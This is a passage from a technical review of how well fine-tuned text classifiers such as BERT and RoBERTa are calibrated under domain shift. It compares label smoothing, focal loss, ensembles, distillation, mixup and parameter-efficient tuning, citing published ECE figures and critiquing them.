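Label smoothing's downward push on the top logit is 0.085 for a prediction with a 10% chance of error and 0.025 for one with a 50% chance. The push is therefore strongest where the prediction is likely to be right, which brings the confidences of right and wrong answers closer together. Xia and colleagues largely undid the damage after training by normalising the logits, dividing each example's logits by a measure of their overall size.

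It is uncertain whether the same happens with fine-tuned encoders on new text, since Xia and colleagues trained their main models from scratch and on images. But their results show that smoothing can improve average confidence while making the ranking of answers by confidence worse. These results and the arithmetic above suggest that smoothing improves ECE on new text mostly by lowering confidence. A developer who wants to pass doubtful answers to a person should therefore check a ranking score before adopting smoothing.

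### Temperature scaling after smoothing

When Desai and Durrett fitted temperatures for the smoothed models, in-domain ECE rose in all six cases, by 0.9 to 2.6 points. This is hard to reconcile with how temperature scaling works. They tried a temperature of 1, which changes nothing, so a search for the lowest ECE should never raise ECE on the development half, and the test half comes from the same dataset.

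The search should also have found a temperature that helped, because the smoothed models were almost certainly underconfident in-domain and a temperature below 1 raises confidence. With three labels, a temperature of 0.6 raises a confidence from 0.90 to 0.98. Documentation for a focal-loss codebase, archived at Ecosyste.ms, gives similar results for image classifiers, including one smoothed network whose ECE fell from 4.3 points to 1.8 with a temperature of 0.8.

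A possible explanation is that the search compared the smoothed models' probabilities with smoothed labels instead of the original ones. It would then have favored confidences that match the smoothed targets, which are too low by design. The table compares the errors that Desai and Durrett measured with the underconfidence that the targets imply, calculated from the ordinary models' accuracies.

| Dataset | Model | Underconfidence implied by the targets | ECE, smoothed | ECE, smoothed and scaled |
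|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | BERT | 8.5 | 7.12 | 8.37 |
| | RoBERTa | 8.7 | 6.38 | 8.70 |
| QQP | BERT | 8.1 | 6.33 | 8.16 |
| | RoBERTa | 8.2 | 6.11 | 8.69 |
| SWAG | BERT | 7.3 | 10.01 | 10.89 |
| | RoBERTa | 7.7 | 8.81 | 11.40 |

On SNLI and QQP, the error after scaling is within half a point of the prediction for both models. The SWAG results don't fit the prediction, because even perfect accuracy would imply only 10 points of underconfidence. Desai and Durrett do not say which labels the search used for the smoothed models, so the explanation is a guess, but an unexpected choice of labels is more likely than a real failure of temperature scaling on these models.

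A correct search might not have helped on new text either. It would have raised confidence to match in-domain accuracy, removing some of the underconfidence that offsets the model's overconfidence on new text. On HellaSWAG, where the smoothed RoBERTa's calibration error was only 2.1 points, a temperature well below 1 would probably have made the model overconfident again. If smoothing works by lowering confidence, its benefit on new text depends on leaving the in-domain error uncorrected.

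Label noise is another reason to use smoothing, as Lu, Huang and Zeng (2025) note in a talk. With two labels, a target of 0.9 is exactly right for an example whose label has a 10% chance of being wrong. Nearly 10% of the labels in TwitterPPDB may be wrong, so a smoothed classifier's lower confidence on tweets could partly match the label errors. However, the gain on TwitterPPDB is modest, and only 0.6 points for RoBERTa.

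### Focal loss, Brier loss and a calibration penalty

Other losses weaken the pressure towards extreme confidence without changing the labels. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by a factor that shrinks as the classifier becomes surer of the correct label:

$$L_{\text{focal}} = -(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\,\log p_y.$$

A $\gamma$ of 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy. Xiao and colleagues follow an earlier recommendation to use $\gamma = 5$ when $p_y$ is below 0.2 and $\gamma = 3$ otherwise. An example with $p_y = 0.1$ then has a loss of 1.36, compared with 2.30 under ordinary cross-entropy, and one with $p_y = 0.9$ has a loss of about 0.0001, compared with 0.11. Focal loss thus concentrates training on examples the classifier still gets wrong, and it falls very little when a confident right answer becomes more confident.

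Unlike log loss and the Brier score, focal loss is not a proper score. Suppose there are two labels and one of them is correct 90% of the time for a certain kind of input. The expected focal loss with $\gamma = 3$ is lowest when the classifier gives that label a probability of about 0.65. With label smoothing at $\alpha = 0.1$, the expected loss is lowest at 0.82. A classifier that minimised either loss perfectly on unlimited data would therefore be underconfident, and considerably more so with focal loss. If a classifier trained with either loss is well calibrated in practice, overfitting must have raised its confidence by about as much as the loss lowered it.

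Similarly, according to *The Devil Is in the Margin* (2022), label smoothing and focal loss both implicitly push the predicted probabilities towards higher entropy, spreading them more evenly over the labels.

Brier loss is the version of the Brier score that adds the squared errors for all labels, with $t_k$ now the unsmoothed target:

$$L_{\text{Brier}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - t_k)^2.$$

With two labels, the slope of the Brier loss with respect to the correct label's logit is $-4p_y(1-p_y)^2$, compared with $-(1-p_y)$ for cross-entropy. At $p_y = 0.99$, the Brier slope is about 25 times smaller, so logits grow more slowly once an answer is right. The slope is also small when $p_y$ is close to 0, so training does little to correct a very confident mistake.

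Maximum mean calibration error (MMCE) measures miscalibration directly. Developers usually add it to cross-entropy as a penalty. ECE is unsuitable for this because its value can jump when a prediction moves from one bin to another. MMCE compares pairs of predictions instead. For a batch of $m$ predictions with confidences $\hat{p}_i$, where $c_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

$$\text{MMCE}^2 = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} (\hat{p}_i - c_i)(\hat{p}_j - c_j)\,k(\hat{p}_i, \hat{p}_j).$$

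The kernel $k$ is 1 when two confidences are equal and falls as they move apart, so it serves the same purpose as the bins. If two predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and only the first is right, their errors are −0.1 and 0.9, and MMCE is 0.4, the difference between their confidence and their accuracy of 0.5. The penalty uses training examples, so if the classifier gets nearly all of them right, it pushes confidence towards 1, even though accuracy on new text may be much lower.

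### The comparison on BERT-base

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base with ordinary cross-entropy, Brier loss, focal loss, label smoothing ($\alpha = 0.1$) and MMCE. They tested each version on the same three domain changes they had used to compare encoders, and again plotted the results without giving exact values.

Focal loss, label smoothing and MMCE calibrated models better overall than cross-entropy and Brier loss. Cross-entropy, focal loss and MMCE gave lower errors in-domain than out-of-domain, while Brier loss and label smoothing did the reverse. Xiao and colleagues recommend focal loss because its ECE was competitively low on all three tasks, both in-domain and out-of-domain. They also found that it lowered confidence most reliably on the new domains, measured by the false alarm rate at 95% recall when detecting text from the new domain.

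The ECE results support the recommendation better than the false alarm rate does. A classifier that is equally accurate on two domains should be equally confident on both, so it would have a poor false alarm rate even if it were perfectly calibrated. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this explains the high rates in sentiment analysis and natural language inference, where their models also predicted well on the new text.

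They also recommend temperature scaling, but they tested it on models trained with cross-entropy and compared the losses without it. Their results therefore don't show whether focal loss still has an advantage over cross-entropy with temperature scaling. They also compared the losses on only one encoder, BERT-base, which had the highest in-domain ECE of the five base models in their main comparison. A loss that reduces confidence may therefore have helped BERT-base more than it would help ELECTRA, the encoder they recommend.

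In a larger study of image classifiers, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as a change of hospital scanner or geographical location. They compared cross-entropy, focal loss, label smoothing and entropy regularisation, which subtracts a multiple of the predictions' entropy from the loss to reward spreading probability over the labels. They kept each method's strength the same across tasks, because a developer can't tune it on shifted data that hasn't arrived yet.

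Roschewitz and colleagues found that label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation gave the best calibrated probabilities under shift before any recalibration. But improvements under shift often came with worse calibration on in-domain data, as they did for BERT and RoBERTa. They also concluded that a special training loss is unnecessary if the developer recalibrates the model afterwards. Both findings held for models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones, but they may not carry over to text. On HellaSWAG, recalibrating BERT and RoBERTa with only in-domain data barely reduced the calibration error, while label smoothing removed more than half of it.

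## Ensembles, dropout averaging and distillation

A single temperature above 1 lowers confidence on both familiar and unfamiliar text. An ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several separately trained models, which lowers confidence only where the models disagree. If they disagree more on unfamiliar text, an ensemble should help most after a change of domain. Ensembles work well for networks trained from scratch but help fine-tuned encoders less. In the broadest comparison on encoders, temperature scaling reduced calibration error more than an ensemble did and used far less compute.

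### Why averaging lowers confidence

Suppose $M$ models each assign a probability $p_k^{(m)}$ to every label $k$. The ensemble predicts the label $k^*$ with the highest average probability, and its confidence is

$$\bar p_{k^*} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{k^*}^{(m)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k p_k^{(m)}.$$

The right-hand side is the members' mean confidence. The inequality holds because no member can give $k^*$ a higher probability than it gives its own top label. The two sides are equal only if $k^*$ is the top label for every member.

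Suppose a five-member ensemble is choosing between two labels, A and B. Four members give A a probability of 0.9, and the fifth gives it 0.1. The ensemble's confidence in A is (4 × 0.9 + 0.1)/5 = 0.74. If all five gave A a probability of 0.9, the ensemble's confidence would be 0.9, even if A were wrong. Averaging therefore can't correct a confident mistake that all the members share.

Averaging also tends to raise accuracy, because the other members' predictions outweigh mistakes that only one or two members make. For overconfident models, higher accuracy and lower confidence both narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy.

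### Networks trained from scratch

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado et al., 2019) compared ensembles of ten networks with several other methods. The image tests used 16 kinds of distortion at five intensities. All the methods had similarly low ECE under mild distortion, but ensembles had the lowest ECE and the highest accuracy under stronger distortion. Ensembles of five networks gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the ordinary one under medium or strong distortion, so extra capacity doesn't explain the gain.

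Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted images, but its ECE rose considerably as distortion increased. On advertising data with some categories randomly replaced, it gave a worse Brier score than no correction.

In their text experiment, Ovadia and colleagues trained a small LSTM, an older type of network, on ten newsgroup topics and tested it on ten others. Only the ensemble consistently spread its probabilities more widely on the new topics. But the test posts belonged to none of the topics the model was trained to recognize, so the result provides little evidence about calibration on out-of-domain text.

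An ensemble does not always improve calibration, even when its networks are trained from scratch. Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022), in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, tested LSTM ensembles on new text for which the original labels were still valid. They measured calibration with adaptive calibration error, a variant of ECE that uses equal-count bins. In Finnish part-of-speech tagging, a single LSTM had an error of 0.40 in-domain and 0.38 on a mixture of hospital records, forum posts, tweets and poetry, while the ensemble had errors of 0.17 and 0.21. In Danish named-entity recognition, the ensemble did slightly worse than the single LSTM, with 0.18 against 0.16 on news and 0.13 against 0.10 on tweets. The Danish result is less certain because there were only 109 sequences of tweets.

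### The ranking for fine-tuned encoders

Xiao and colleagues compared temperature scaling with three kinds of averaging on the same encoders and domain changes that they had used to compare pretraining methods:

- **Ensemble.** They fine-tuned five models separately and averaged their probabilities.
- **Dropout averaging.** Dropout sets some of a network's internal values to zero at random during training, and developers normally turn it off afterwards. Xiao and colleagues left it on, ran each input through the model ten times and averaged the results.
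- **Bayesian last layer.** Training gives each weight in the last layer a distribution of plausible values instead of a single value. They drew 50 sets of weights for each input and averaged the results.

Temperature scaling lowered ECE the most, followed by dropout averaging and then the ensemble, while the Bayesian last layer raised it. As with temperature scaling, the improvements from averaging were generally larger out-of-domain. These results also appear only as plots.

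Ovadia and colleagues also found that Bayesian last layers did worse than an uncorrected network on distorted images. A likely reason is that every draw of the weights uses the same encoder vector. If the encoder gives an unfamiliar text almost the same vector as a familiar one, every draw will produce almost the same prediction for both.

On HellaSWAG, dropout averaging and the Bayesian layer reduced the number of errors but made the probabilities more extreme, which often led to overconfidence. This is compatible with the inequality above, which only prevents the average of ten dropout passes from being more confident than the mean confidence of those passes. The average can still be more confident than the same model with dropout turned off.

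*An Overview of Uncertainty Calibration for Text Classification and the Role of Distillation* (Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal, 2021) gives exact figures for ensembles and temperature scaling, using RoBERTa fine-tuned on GLUE, a standard collection of English classification tasks. The ensembles had only two members, and the temperature scaling learned a separate temperature for each input. On the four largest datasets, tested in-domain, the ensemble lowered ECE by 0.8 or 0.9 points and temperature scaling by 2.1 to 2.5. A larger ensemble might have done better, but the order agrees with Xiao and colleagues' ranking.

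Whether ensembles calibrate better than dropout averaging is less certain. Kim, Na and colleagues (2023), in *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers*, compared the two on BERT and RoBERTa, using three datasets and two amounts of training data. The ensemble had the lower ECE in all 12 comparisons. But they tested only in-domain and used at most five dropout passes, half as many as Xiao and colleagues. They also chose the dropout rate by accuracy, which may have favoured rates too low to affect confidence much.

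### Whether the shared checkpoint is to blame

Xiao and colleagues suggest that ensembles of fine-tuned encoders may be less effective because every member starts from the same pretrained checkpoint, which makes their errors strongly correlated. Networks trained from scratch start from different random weights, whereas members of a fine-tuned ensemble, as Kim and colleagues point out, initially differ only in a newly added layer near the output.

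The explanation is plausible, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest it is incomplete. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on all or a tenth of each training set. The table gives ECE, averaged over five runs, for question types (TREC), film reviews (SST-2) and newsgroup topics.

| Dataset | Single model, 10% of data | Ensemble, 10% of data | Single model, all data | Ensemble, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
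| TREC | 4.08 | 2.89 | 2.41 | 2.09 |
| SST-2 | 7.42 | 4.88 | 4.13 | 3.10 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 11.37 | 7.51 | 9.51 | 7.90 |

The ensemble removed 29% to 34% of the calibration error with a tenth of the data, but only 13% to 25% with all the data. For BERT, it removed 29% to 34% with a tenth of the data and 19% to 20% with all of it. The members started from the same checkpoint each time, so the difference must arise during fine-tuning.

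Kim and colleagues found that ensemble members trained on all the data disagreed less often. They attribute this to overfitting, because each member fits the same training examples closely. In support of this, members disagreed more when trained on blended examples (mixup), or when Brier loss and a penalty for confident predictions replaced cross-entropy. However, models trained on little data also make more mistakes, so they can disagree more often regardless of overfitting.

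Training set size might explain part of Xiao and colleagues' result too. Their training sets had between 25,000 and 393,000 examples, while Kim and colleagues' largest had about 9,100. If ensemble members agree more as the training set grows, ensembles should have helped less in Xiao and colleagues' study.

Fine-tuning may also remove information that every ensemble member would need. Ulmer and colleagues found in their Danish experiments that pretrained models' uncertainty became less informative on tweets when the models had more training data. They measured informativeness by the rank correlation between a model's uncertainty about each token and its loss on that token. The correlation fell from 0.42 on news to 0.17 on tweets for BERT with dropout averaging, but was 0.44 on news and 0.45 on tweets for the LSTM ensemble.

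Ensembling can't be the reason for this difference, because a single LSTM also kept most of its correlation (0.50 and 0.47). Ulmer and colleagues speculate that fine-tuned models forget features that would otherwise make them uncertain about unfamiliar text. If all members of an ensemble forgot the same features, averaging would not restore those features. Ulmer and colleagues could not check this because they did not test ensembles of BERT models.

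Comparing five models from one checkpoint with five from different checkpoints or encoders, matched for average accuracy, would test the shared-checkpoint explanation directly, but none of these studies does this. Disagreement among BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, for example, might be more useful than disagreement among several copies of RoBERTa.

### Distilling calibration into one model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the probabilities of another model or an ensemble, the teacher. The loss combines ordinary cross-entropy with a penalty for differing from the teacher:

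$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\,D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p^{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p^{\text{student}}\bigr).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. The teacher's probabilities act like smoothed labels, except that the amount of smoothing varies between examples. If the teacher's confidence is 0.95 on one example and 0.60 on a more ambiguous one, the student learns to be less confident about the second.

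Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal first tested whether a student acquires its teacher's calibration as well as its accuracy. For the entailment dataset RTE, they built teachers with one to six ensemble members and a wide range of temperatures. Changing the temperature alters a teacher's calibration but barely affects its accuracy. The students' calibration error generally rose and fell with their teachers'.

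In their main experiment, they scaled two RoBERTa models separately, averaged their probabilities and distilled the result into a third. Distillation often divides the teacher's and student's logits by the same temperature during training. The student then matches the teacher only after scaling, so its unscaled probabilities may still be too extreme. A second version of their method therefore scales only the teacher's logits, using the temperature that minimises the teacher's error on validation data.

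The table gives averages over eight in-domain tests and 11 tests on other datasets.

| Model | ECE in-domain | ECE on other datasets | Brier score on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 5.80 | 19.30 | 0.290 |
| Ensemble of two | 6.10 | 16.61 | 0.276 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.39 | 16.35 | 0.275 |
| Scaled ensemble (teacher) | 4.51 | 15.39 | 0.267 |
| Student of the scaled ensemble | 5.66 | 17.17 | 0.281 |
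| Student, with a fitted teacher temperature | 4.93 | 15.52 | 0.272 |
| Student of an unscaled ensemble | 6.13 | 19.89 | 0.295 |

When the teacher's temperature is fitted, the student has nearly the same ECE on other datasets as the scaled ensemble. But when the teacher is an unscaled ensemble, the student does slightly worse than an uncorrected model, although the ensemble has an ECE almost 3 points lower. Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal estimate that about 41% of the improvement from ensembling carries over to the student, compared with 111% of the improvement from temperature scaling. These are medians over nine measures of calibration.

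This is understandable if the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities only for training examples. Scaling changes those probabilities on almost every example, so the student can learn its effect from any set of examples. An ensemble adds disagreement on unfamiliar text, but its members mostly agree on the examples they were trained on, so the student's training data contains little of that disagreement.

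The averages over other datasets need careful interpretation because accuracy is only 53% to 55% and some of the datasets define the task differently, so the shift is wider than a change of domain. Two of the 11 tests use WNLI, where the accuracies suggest a test set of only 36 items, and one of these two tests accounts for more than half of the ensemble's average gain. Without the two WNLI tests, the average ECE is 15.2 points for the uncorrected model, 14.2 for the ensemble, 12.9 for temperature scaling and 11.7 for the student with a fitted teacher temperature.

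The two paraphrase datasets, QQP and MRPC, are the closest match to an ordinary change of domain; MRPC contains sentences from news stories. The ensemble did not lower ECE in either direction. Temperature scaling lowered it by 5.3 points from QQP to MRPC but raised it by 0.9 in the reverse direction, and the student with a fitted teacher temperature had almost the same results. Distillation is a promising way to avoid the computation needed to run an ensemble, but these results show no clear advantage over temperature scaling for paraphrase detection.

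### Training and inference costs

Kim and colleagues timed RoBERTa on one graphics processor. The table gives their figures for 20 Newsgroups, with two ensemble members or two dropout passes. MIMO is a kind of ensemble that needs less computation. Its members have their own first and last attention layers but share the layers in between.

| Method | Training (seconds) | Testing (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
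| Single model | 1,495 | 29.5 |
| Dropout averaging | 1,495 | 58.8 |
| MIMO | 1,720 | 34.0 |
| Ensemble | 3,027 | 58.8 |

An ensemble of two models doubles training and inference time, and one of five would take about five times as long as a single model. Dropout averaging adds no training time, but the ten passes that Xiao and colleagues used would make inference about ten times as slow. MIMO adds about 15% to training and inference time. Its ECE on 20 Newsgroups was lower than the ensemble's with a tenth of the data (5.6 points against 7.5) but higher with all the data (8.7 against 7.9).

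Distilling an ensemble of $N$ models requires $N+1$ rounds of training, after which the student runs as fast as a single model. Distillation therefore suits a classifier that will process a lot of text. Temperature scaling takes much less compute, since it needs one trained model and one pass per input. For much larger models, LoRA can reduce the storage an ensemble needs, because the members share one set of frozen weights.

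### Scaling before or after averaging

A developer who combines an ensemble with temperature scaling can scale each member before averaging or scale the averaged probabilities. The two orders give different results because averaging well-calibrated models usually produces an underconfident ensemble.

If three two-label classifiers always report 80% confidence, are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, they all agree on 52% of inputs, and the ensemble's confidence there is 80%. On the other 48%, two outvote one and the confidence is 60%. The ensemble's mean confidence is therefore 70.4% but its accuracy is 89.6%, so it is underconfident by about 19 points even though each member is perfectly calibrated. Applying a temperature of 0.3 after averaging would correct nearly all of this. If the members always made the same errors, the ensemble would remain calibrated, and it would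 not matter whether temperature scaling came before or after averaging.

Fitting one temperature after averaging is therefore the safer choice for text from the training domain. This needs only the averaged probabilities, not logits.

Scaling before averaging causes underconfidence, which could offset some of the overconfidence on a new domain, as it does with label smoothing. Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal scaled first. Their scaled ensemble had a slightly higher ECE than temperature scaling alone in-domain (4.5 against 4.4 points) and a lower one on other datasets (15.4 against 16.4). Averaging could explain this pattern if it lowered confidence a little too far in-domain, but they did not try the reverse order or report the direction of the error.

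Kim and colleagues saw a similar effect when they built ensembles from models already regularised with Brier loss, a confidence penalty and mixup. On TREC with all the training data, ensembling regularised RoBERTa models raised ECE from 2.0 to 2.8 points, even though log loss improved. With a tenth of the data, ECE rose from 2.2 to 3.2 points. The test set has only about 500 questions, so these differences are uncertain. On SST-2 and 20 Newsgroups, where the single regularised models had a higher ECE, ensembling lowered it.

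## Fine-tuning with interpolated examples or ties to the pretrained model

Label smoothing and focal loss change how a classifier learns from the examples it has. Other methods add training examples made by blending existing ones, or keep the model close to its pretrained state. Some of them lower the expected calibration error (ECE) on tweets and HellaSWAG far more than a temperature fitted on in-domain data does. But the researchers used labelled examples from the new domain to choose some of the settings behind the best results, and developers often lack such examples.

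### Mixup

Mixup trains a classifier on weighted averages of two examples and their labels:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

With $\lambda = 0.8$, blending an entailment example with a contradiction example gives a target of 0.8 for entailment and 0.2 for contradiction. Words cannot be averaged, so plain Mixup blends the input embeddings, and a variant called Manifold-mixup blends the features from the last layer.

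In *On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup*, Park and Caragea (2022) tested both on Desai and Durrett's dataset pairs. They drew $\lambda$ from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1, so most blends consist mainly of one example. The table gives RoBERTa's ECE on the new datasets, averaged over five runs. "Guided Mixup" is their own version.

| Method | MNLI | MNLI, scaled | TwitterPPDB | TwitterPPDB, scaled | HellaSWAG | HellaSWAG, scaled |
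|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.62 | 1.46 | 9.55 | 7.86 | 11.93 | 11.22 |
| Plain Mixup | 16.85 | 5.65 | 11.03 | 5.41 | 7.02 | 3.90 |
| Manifold-mixup | 19.78 | 7.65 | 7.18 | 8.76 | 5.63 | 3.43 |
| Guided Mixup | 1.41 | 1.18 | 3.94 | 1.89 | 2.40 | 2.08 |
| Guided Mixup with label smoothing | 1.37 | 1.60 | 3.96 | 2.67 | 1.86 | 1.70 |

Plain Mixup more than quadruples the calibration error on MNLI. BERT's results suggest that overconfidence is the cause. With plain Mixup, BERT has 88.8% accuracy and an ECE of 7.7 points on SNLI, and 69.2% accuracy and an ECE of 19.5 points on MNLI. An underconfident classifier's calibration error would normally shrink as its accuracy fell, so BERT is probably overconfident on both datasets, which would put its mean confidence at about 97% on SNLI and 89% on MNLI.

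That is surprising, because blended labels should lower confidence. Kong and colleagues found that plain Mixup reduced BERT's in-domain ECE on all six of their datasets, for instance from 9.2 to 6.0 points on 15 newsgroup topics. They tuned the blending strength on each dataset, while Park and Caragea used one strength throughout, which may explain part of the disagreement.

### Choosing which examples to blend

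Guided Mixup replaces random partners with selected ones:

1. Train the classifier once. After each epoch, record every example's margin, which is the correct label's logit minus the largest other logit.
2. Average each example's margins over the epochs. Examples above the median count as easy, and the rest as hard or ambiguous.
3. Train again. For each example, compute a "saliency map", the absolute slope of the loss with respect to each logit. In the other half of the data, find the examples whose maps are most and least similar to it, measured by cosine similarity.
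4. Blend the example with each of these partners. The original example's loss has a weight of 0.8, and each blend's loss has a weight of 0.1.

Park and Caragea intend the similar partner to improve in-domain calibration and the dissimilar one to imitate text from another domain. But the slope of the loss with respect to a logit is $p_k - t_k$, the predicted probability minus the target, so the map describes the classifier's error rather than the text. Suppose the classifier rates an entailment pair 0.7 entailment and 0.3 neutral, and a neutral pair 0.7 neutral and 0.3 entailment. Both pairs have the map (0.3, 0.3, 0), so they count as perfectly similar, whatever their sentences are about.

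With two labels, as in QQP, this definition cannot distinguish similar partners from dissimilar ones. The probabilities and the targets both sum to 1, so the two entries of the map are always equal, and every pair of examples has a cosine similarity of 1. Yet when Park and Caragea removed the similar partner from the label-smoothed version, RoBERTa's ECE on TwitterPPDB rose from 4.0 to 10.4 points. Their code may use a different definition, or the blends may help for reasons unrelated to similarity.

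The split into easy and hard examples seems to matter more on the other two pairs. Without it, ECE rises from 1.4 to 11.3 points on MNLI and from 1.9 to 12.5 on HellaSWAG. But 11.3 points on MNLI is three times the error of ordinary fine-tuning, which is hard to explain when the blends carry only a fifth of the weight in the loss.

### Small steps on and off the data

Kong and colleagues object that averaging two distant examples can produce a vector unlike any real text. Their method moves each example only slightly, in two different ways, and adds a penalty for each:

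$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + R_{\text{on}} + R_{\text{off}}.$$

For $R_{\text{on}}$, the software pairs each example with a random partner from the same batch. It shifts each coordinate of the example's embedding by at most 0.0001, in the direction that brings the encoder's features closer to the partner's. The target becomes 90% the example's label and 10% the partner's, so a post about hockey paired with one about space has a target of 0.9 for hockey and 0.1 for space. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this target and the classifier's probabilities.

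For $R_{\text{off}}$, the software shifts the embedding about ten times as far, in the direction that increases the loss. Kong and colleagues assume that this direction leads away from real text. The penalty is the negative entropy of the probabilities, which is lowest when they are uniform.

On 20 newsgroup topics, the method lowered BERT's in-domain ECE from 11.6 points to 4.4, compared with 8.2 for temperature scaling and 6.2 for label smoothing. Some of this gain may come from the labels alone, because the first shift hardly moves the example and mixing in 10% of a random partner's label resembles label smoothing.

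Kong and colleagues tested on outliers rather than on the same task in a new domain. Their score for detecting film-review sentences as outliers rose from 21.7 to 63.9, but only to 43.9 without the second penalty. For posts on unseen newsgroup topics, the score rose only from 2.7 to 9.7. These gains are weak evidence about calibration on MNLI or TwitterPPDB, where uniform probabilities would be badly underconfident.

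### Comparing the explanations of right and wrong answers

In *Calibration Meets Explanation*, Li, Hu and Chen (2022) assume that a confident answer should rest on a few indicative words. During training, they score each word by multiplying the attention it receives from the marker at the start of the text by the gradient of the output with respect to that attention. They normalise the scores to sum to 1 and take the Euclidean length of the resulting vector, which is 1 if a single word has all the weight and 0.2 if 25 words share it equally.

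Multiplying the length by the classifier's confidence gives a strength $s$ for each answer. The training loss then penalises every pair in a batch in which a wrong answer $i$ is stronger than a right answer $j$:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + c\sum_{i\ \text{wrong},\ j\ \text{right}} \max(0,\ s_i - s_j)^2.$$

If the wrong answer has a confidence of 0.9 and a length of 0.5, its strength is 0.45. A right answer with a confidence of 0.8 and a length of 0.4 has a strength of 0.32, so the pair adds $0.13^2$, or about 0.017, to the sum. The penalty directly encourages the model to rank right answers above wrong ones, but Li and colleagues report only accuracy and ECE, so its effect on ranking is unknown.

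Without temperature scaling, the method lowers RoBERTa's ECE on MNLI from 3.6 points to 1.6. It hardly helps on TwitterPPDB, where ECE is 9.3 points. On HellaSWAG, ECE is 9.0 points, no better than the 8.8 that He and colleagues got from ordinary fine-tuning. With temperature scaling, ECE falls to 1.7 points on TwitterPPDB and 1.4 on HellaSWAG.

That improvement probably depends on labels from the new datasets. RoBERTa's ECE on SWAG was 1.2 points before scaling and 0.7 after, so its mean confidence there changed by at most 1.9 points. A temperature with so small an effect on SWAG would be unlikely to remove 7.6 points of calibration error on HellaSWAG. Li and colleagues write that they searched for temperatures on "development sets" with stored logits for each dataset, which suggests that they fitted a separate temperature on HellaSWAG. If so, their scaled results are not comparable with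 the scaled baselines beside them, because Desai and Durrett obtained those baselines with in-domain temperatures.

Desai and Durrett's RoBERTa was right on 59% of the development half of HellaSWAG but only 42% of the test half. Li and colleagues' RoBERTa gets 42.0% on the development half and 41.9% on the test half. If both used the same split, as the item counts suggest, the halves are about equally hard, and something in Desai and Durrett's development runs or reporting caused the difference. Their high calibration errors on the test half then look more representative of HellaSWAG than their low ones on the development half.

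### Freezing or anchoring the pretrained weights

To test whether forgetting causes overconfidence, He and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with five existing methods that keep more of the pretrained model. Three of them freeze the encoder and train small additions and the task head:

- **Adapters** are small modules after each sub-layer. Each compresses the layer's vector to fewer numbers, expands it again and passes on the result.
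- **LoRA** adds a product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix $W_0$ in the attention layers:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ has 768 rows and columns, it holds 589,824 weights. With a rank of 8, $B$ is 768 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 768, so training changes 12,288 numbers, about 2% as many. Prefix tuning adds trainable vectors to the keys and values that each attention layer uses, as if extra words came before the text.

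The other two methods train all the weights but keep them near their pretrained values $w_0$. Decay towards the pretrained weights adds the penalty $\frac{c}{2}\|w - w_0\|^2$ to the loss. Mixout randomly replaces weights with their pretrained values at each training step. He et al. used a replacement probability of 0.9.

### Joint training on masked words

A model can keep its weights near their old values and still lose an ability, or change its weights and keep it. He and colleagues therefore proposed to preserve an ability directly, by having the model predict hidden words throughout fine-tuning. In its basic form, the loss is

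$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + a\,L_{\text{mask}}, \qquad L_{\text{mask}} = -\sum_{i \in M}\log p(x_i \mid x_{\setminus M}),$$

where $M$ is the set of hidden words and $x_{\setminus M}$ is the text that remains visible. The encoder is shared, while separate output layers classify the example and predict the words.

The masked text needs no labels, so it can come from anywhere. One version uses the task's own training text. The other uses WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles that stands in for the pretraining corpus. He and colleagues also tried replacing the hidden word as the target with the original model's whole distribution over the vocabulary, which turns the second term into distillation from the pretrained model:

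$$L_{\text{mask}} = \sum_{i \in M} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_0(x_i \mid x_{\setminus M}) \,\|\, p(x_i \mid x_{\setminus M})\bigr).$$

Here $p_0$ is the pretrained model before fine-tuning. If it assigns substantial probability to three words for a gap, the fine-tuned model learns to do the same. A last term, $b\,\|f(x)\|$, penalises long encoder vectors. Shorter vectors give smaller logits, and He and colleagues found that the penalty has an effect similar to temperature scaling.

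### Results on the three dataset pairs

The table gives uncorrected ECE for RoBERTa-base, averaged over five runs. He et al. ran every method in the table except guided Mixup, whose results they copied. They list this method as "Mixup", although it is the guided version with label smoothing.

| Method | SNLI | MNLI | QQP | TwitterPPDB | SWAG | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.21 | 4.06 | 2.44 | 10.09 | 1.38 | 8.80 |
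| Guided Mixup with label smoothing | 1.28 | 1.37 | 2.18 | 3.96 | 1.12 | 1.86 |
| Adapters | 1.32 | 1.98 | 1.37 | 9.84 | 3.25 | 11.13 |
| LoRA | 1.28 | 1.70 | 1.05 | 8.55 | 5.12 | 4.38 |
| Prefix tuning | 1.68 | 1.53 | 1.46 | 8.02 | 4.20 | 5.76 |
| Decay towards pretrained weights | 1.71 | 0.87 | 1.25 | 8.01 | 1.29 | 8.21 |
| Mixout | 1.70 | 1.14 | 1.17 | 5.75 | 0.78 | 7.52 |
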